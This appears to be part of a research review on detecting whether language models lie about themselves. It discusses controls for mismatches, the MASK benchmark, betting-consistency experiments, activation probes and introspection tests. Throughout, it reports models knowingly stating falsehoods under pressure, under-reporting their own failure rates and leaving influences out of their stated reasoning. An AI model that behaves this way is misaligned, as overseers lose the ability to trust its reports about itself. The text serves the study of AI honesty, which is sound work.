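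Asking the model about a harmless habit, such as starting an answer by complimenting the question, can test whether carelessness explains a low self-report. Suppose the model does this 40% of the time, forecasts 40% when scored, and guesses 5% when unscored. It has little to gain from hiding the habit, so it probably takes less care over unscored questions in general. If its unscored answer about the harmless habit is accurate and only its answer about giving in is too low, carelessness is a much weaker explanation.

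The tester can vary the stake by asking the same question for different audiences. One prompt might come from a customer deciding whether to buy, and another from an engineer looking for faults. A sincere mistake shouldn't depend on the audience. But the model may interpret the customer's prompt as a request for sales copy, and an instruction can explain a false answer just as well as a motive can. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt that told Google's Gemma 3 to answer a question about viruses with only a letter, and said that a correct answer would help the user make a bioweapon. Gemma frequently gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. An attempt to fool the user would not have included that explanation. Gemma seems to have combined its tendency to refuse with the instruction to write one letter.

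The control with the test results works like an experiment on the dog. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a conditioned response. Likewise, a model trying to create a false impression gains nothing by saying 5% to somebody who has the logs, while a model answering by reflex would still say it. The prompt must not reveal what the logs show, because an honestly mistaken model could then correct itself just by reading the prompt.

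Another check is to change the information a model is given and see whether its answer changes. Hofstätter and colleagues gave their fruit-trained model a text saying that apples have low potassium, and it claimed that they have high potassium. When the text said high, it denied that apples were a good source. The model contradicted the text both times, which they classify as lying. A learned rule to reverse anything about fruit would produce the same answers, so the result doesn't establish an intent to deceive. If the model had given the same answer for both texts, its behaviour alone couldn't have shown what it accepted as true.

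A tester could use two sets of instructions under which the chat model gives in 10% and 70% of the time. If its self-report to users is 5% under both, that report alone doesn't show what the model believes. Scored forecasts of 10% and 70% would be evidence that the model tracked the change but left it out of what it told users.

### How much one mismatch should change the tester's mind

In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 models are dishonest about a certain behaviour. The test finds a mismatch in 80% of the dishonest models, but also in 30% of the honest ones, because of misreadings, role-play and other causes.

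| | Dishonest models flagged | Honest models flagged | Dishonest share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 80 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 23% |
| Controls cut false alarms to 5% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |

Without controls, a mismatch raises the probability that a model is dishonest from 10% to about 23%. With controls that cut the false alarm rate to 5%, it raises the probability to 64%.

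Controls may also make the test miss some dishonest models. If they cut detection from 80% to 60% while reducing false alarms to 5%, a flagged model has a 57% chance of being dishonest, so the controls are still well worth using. The result depends more on how common dishonesty is among the models tested. If only 1% are dishonest, a flagged model has just a 14% chance of being dishonest, even if the controlled test still detects 80% of dishonest models.

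Repeating the test helps only if the second run can go wrong for different reasons. Two mismatches with independent errors would raise the probability from 10% to 44%, even without controls. But a model that misread the question once will probably misread it again, in which case the second mismatch adds almost no evidence.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the real detection and false-alarm rates. To measure them, a tester needs models known to be lying and models known to be sincere. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples. Researchers can train a model to make false statements, but they still can't be sure whether it believes them. Several studies nevertheless compare what models say with some other sign of what they believe.

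### MASK: statements under pressure

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, uses facts about the world, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false claim would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. MASK also puts the same question to the model three times in separate, neutral prompts, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers conflict, MASK treats the model as having no belief and doesn't record a lie. Otherwise, another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program records a lie if the claim made under pressure contradicts the neutral one.

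Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time. After each answer, Ren and colleagues tried to take GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive answers.

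MASK includes a self-report and an estimate of belief, but unlike the pushback test, it doesn't measure behaviour or use a scoring rule. It treats the answer a model gives consistently without pressure as the model's belief. A model's answer today can't change the poverty rate in 2020, so the no-influence assumption holds and a tester could easily add a scored forecast.

The main worry about MASK is that models may be role-playing. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. There has been, but the agent has a reason to deny it. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such instructions were likely to occur in real use. The larger, newer models generally rated most MASK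 prompts as much less plausible than real ones, although the question itself may have led them to identify the scenes as artificial. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompts.

MASK doesn't measure belief for scenes like this one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the benchmark's six types of pressure, in which the prompt supplies the facts, has no neutral question because the model already has those facts. If the model takes the scene as fiction, it doesn't believe there was a breach, so its denial doesn't contradict its beliefs. GPT-4o's admissions don't settle whether it took the scene as fiction, because an actor would also agree after a play that the character had said something false.

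The objection is weaker for well-known facts. A model that gives the right poverty figure whenever someone asks neutrally, but a wrong one in a draft that could mislead readers, has probably written something it doesn't believe, which is a lie by Wang and colleagues' definition. MASK is reasonable evidence that models knowingly state falsehoods under pressure, but weaker evidence that they intend to deceive, because Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios and didn't check for it in each answer.

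Later scores vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases, and in 81.2% after an intervention on its internal activity. The improvement suggests many of the false answers didn't come from ignorance, though the intervention might also have made the model less likely to role-play.

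These percentages aren't all comparable. Ren and colleagues' overall honesty score counts evasive answers as honest because they aren't lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4% on this measure, but none of the models they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the benchmark, lets the tester choose how many times to assess each statement and records a lie if any attempt contains one. A model that lies on 30% of independent attempts would count as lying on 30% of statements with one attempt each and 83% with five. The questions can also differ, since Scale Labs bases its leaderboard on a private part of the dataset.

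It is also unclear how far a MASK score predicts deception elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of the test on twelve models that can process images, and compared the scores with how often each model won as the impostor in a social deduction game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model. The relationship was not significant in any statistical test, although twelve models are too few to rule one out. Winning as an impostor also takes skill, and the rules allow lying.

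### Bets that contradict stated confidence

A strictly proper score is equivalent to a large collection of bets, so a model's bets ought to agree with its forecasts. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested this on seven models in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025). They obtained each model's confidence about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's odds and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

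No model bet on the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment. Models in the GPT series often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain this, because all but one of the models always chose the right side in a simpler version with a fair coin. The bets were also consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal the model was supposed to maximise, the directions of its bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9.

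In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and tool use were almost unrelated.

In a third experiment, similar to the pushback test, Pal and colleagues told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. The models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, but this tendency was only moderate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, and the two Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller models.

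Good calibration didn't guarantee consistent action. Across the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged only 0.17. Confidence stated in words had an average calibration error of 0.13, against 0.43 for confidence computed from the network's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Yet the stated confidences agreed less well with what the models did, with an average consistency of 0.36 against 0.47, where 1 is perfect. (This comparison is rough, because the challenge experiment didn't use stated confidence.)

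The models' bets against their own stated confidence are evidence of inconsistency, not dishonesty. The models had nobody to mislead and nothing obvious to gain, and by their own estimates these bets could only lower their expected winnings. Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods of obtaining confidence may miss the belief that guides the action, that the models may have no fixed internal confidence, or both.

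Either cause weakens the first step of the argument against the chat model. Its forecast of 40% may have little connection to what it relies on when it isn't asked for a forecast. The experiments didn't score the confidences, and scoring might have brought them closer to the bets. A tester can check for a mismatch by asking the chat model for a forecast of its next run and also offering it bets on that run. If it forecasts 40% but turns down a ticket priced at 20% of its payout, while accepting other tickets at sensible prices, the forecast is doubtful evidence of a belief.

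### Information that a model represents but doesn't state

Researchers can also look for a belief inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activity without changing the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues used probes to estimate whether answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events would turn out to be correct.

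When the model stated a confidence of about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, about half the 0.093 of the stated confidence. These results don't show that the model had an internal estimate of 44% and reported 75%, because the researchers trained the probe on whether answers were correct. The probe could have learned that this model was overconfident even if the model itself had no such information. The probe was also no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a ranking accuracy of 0.756 against 0.758. Most of its advantage could therefore come from recalibration, which a tester can do with the stated numbers alone.

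There is better evidence that a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, had internal information about which answers were right that its stated confidence left out. A probe of its internal activity reached a ranking accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. The probe kept a clear lead after the researchers removed cases in which the model had given a probability partway through its reasoning.

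Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecasting model's written reasoning reflected the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt, which moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's output usually moved in the same direction as the forecast in these cases too. Each forecast averaged only three answers, so some of the shifts may have been ordinary variation.

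A reasoning text that doesn't mention an influence is incomplete but not necessarily a lie, although the researchers call their probe a lie detector. The model may be unable to tell which article changed its forecast. When the researchers inserted a misleading article instead, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12. A model trying to conceal its sources would presumably have cited the article less often. The study shows that models' accounts of themselves can omit what affected them, but it contains no sign of intent to deceive.

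A tester could train a similar probe to predict from the first part of a conversation whether the chat model will give in. If the probe gave 40% while the model wrote 5%, the information behind the higher estimate would be present in the network. That wouldn't make the 40% estimate the model's belief, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

### Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

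When the chat model says 5% both times but gives in 40% of the time, it would help to know whether its self-description is connected at all to what produces its behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* tests for such a connection without using the content of the description.

The researchers trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters. One character might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The training examples showed the choices without stating the preferences behind them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each feature. Early in training, one 32-billion-parameter model already chose well but described its weights badly, with a correlation of 0.25 between its stated weights and those implied by its choices. Later in training the correlation rose to 0.83, even though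 the model had not been trained to describe its weights.

The researchers built 32 pairs of models from these two stages. Both models in a pair made similar choices for the same new character, but only one described its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to describing, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 0.16 to 0.36. Parts that mattered for one task were also more useful for the other in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the training's effect.

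The test separates the two groups better than it classifies a single model. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.10, so the groups overlap. If the similarities followed normal curves, about 69% of the accurate models and 10% of the inaccurate ones would score above a cut-off of 0.21. The researchers treat a high similarity as evidence of an accurate description, but a low one as only weak evidence against it. They add that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which describes itself correctly through some process unconnected with its choices.

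The models that misjudged themselves in this experiment had no reason to mislead anyone, so the result is about self-knowledge, not honesty. We can't yet use it to tell an ignorant chat model from a lying one. A model that works out its true rate and then reports a lower one would be using information about its behaviour, so it might show a high similarity. A model that has learned to write "5%" whenever someone asks about its faults would probably show a low similarity, just like a model that doesn't know its rate.
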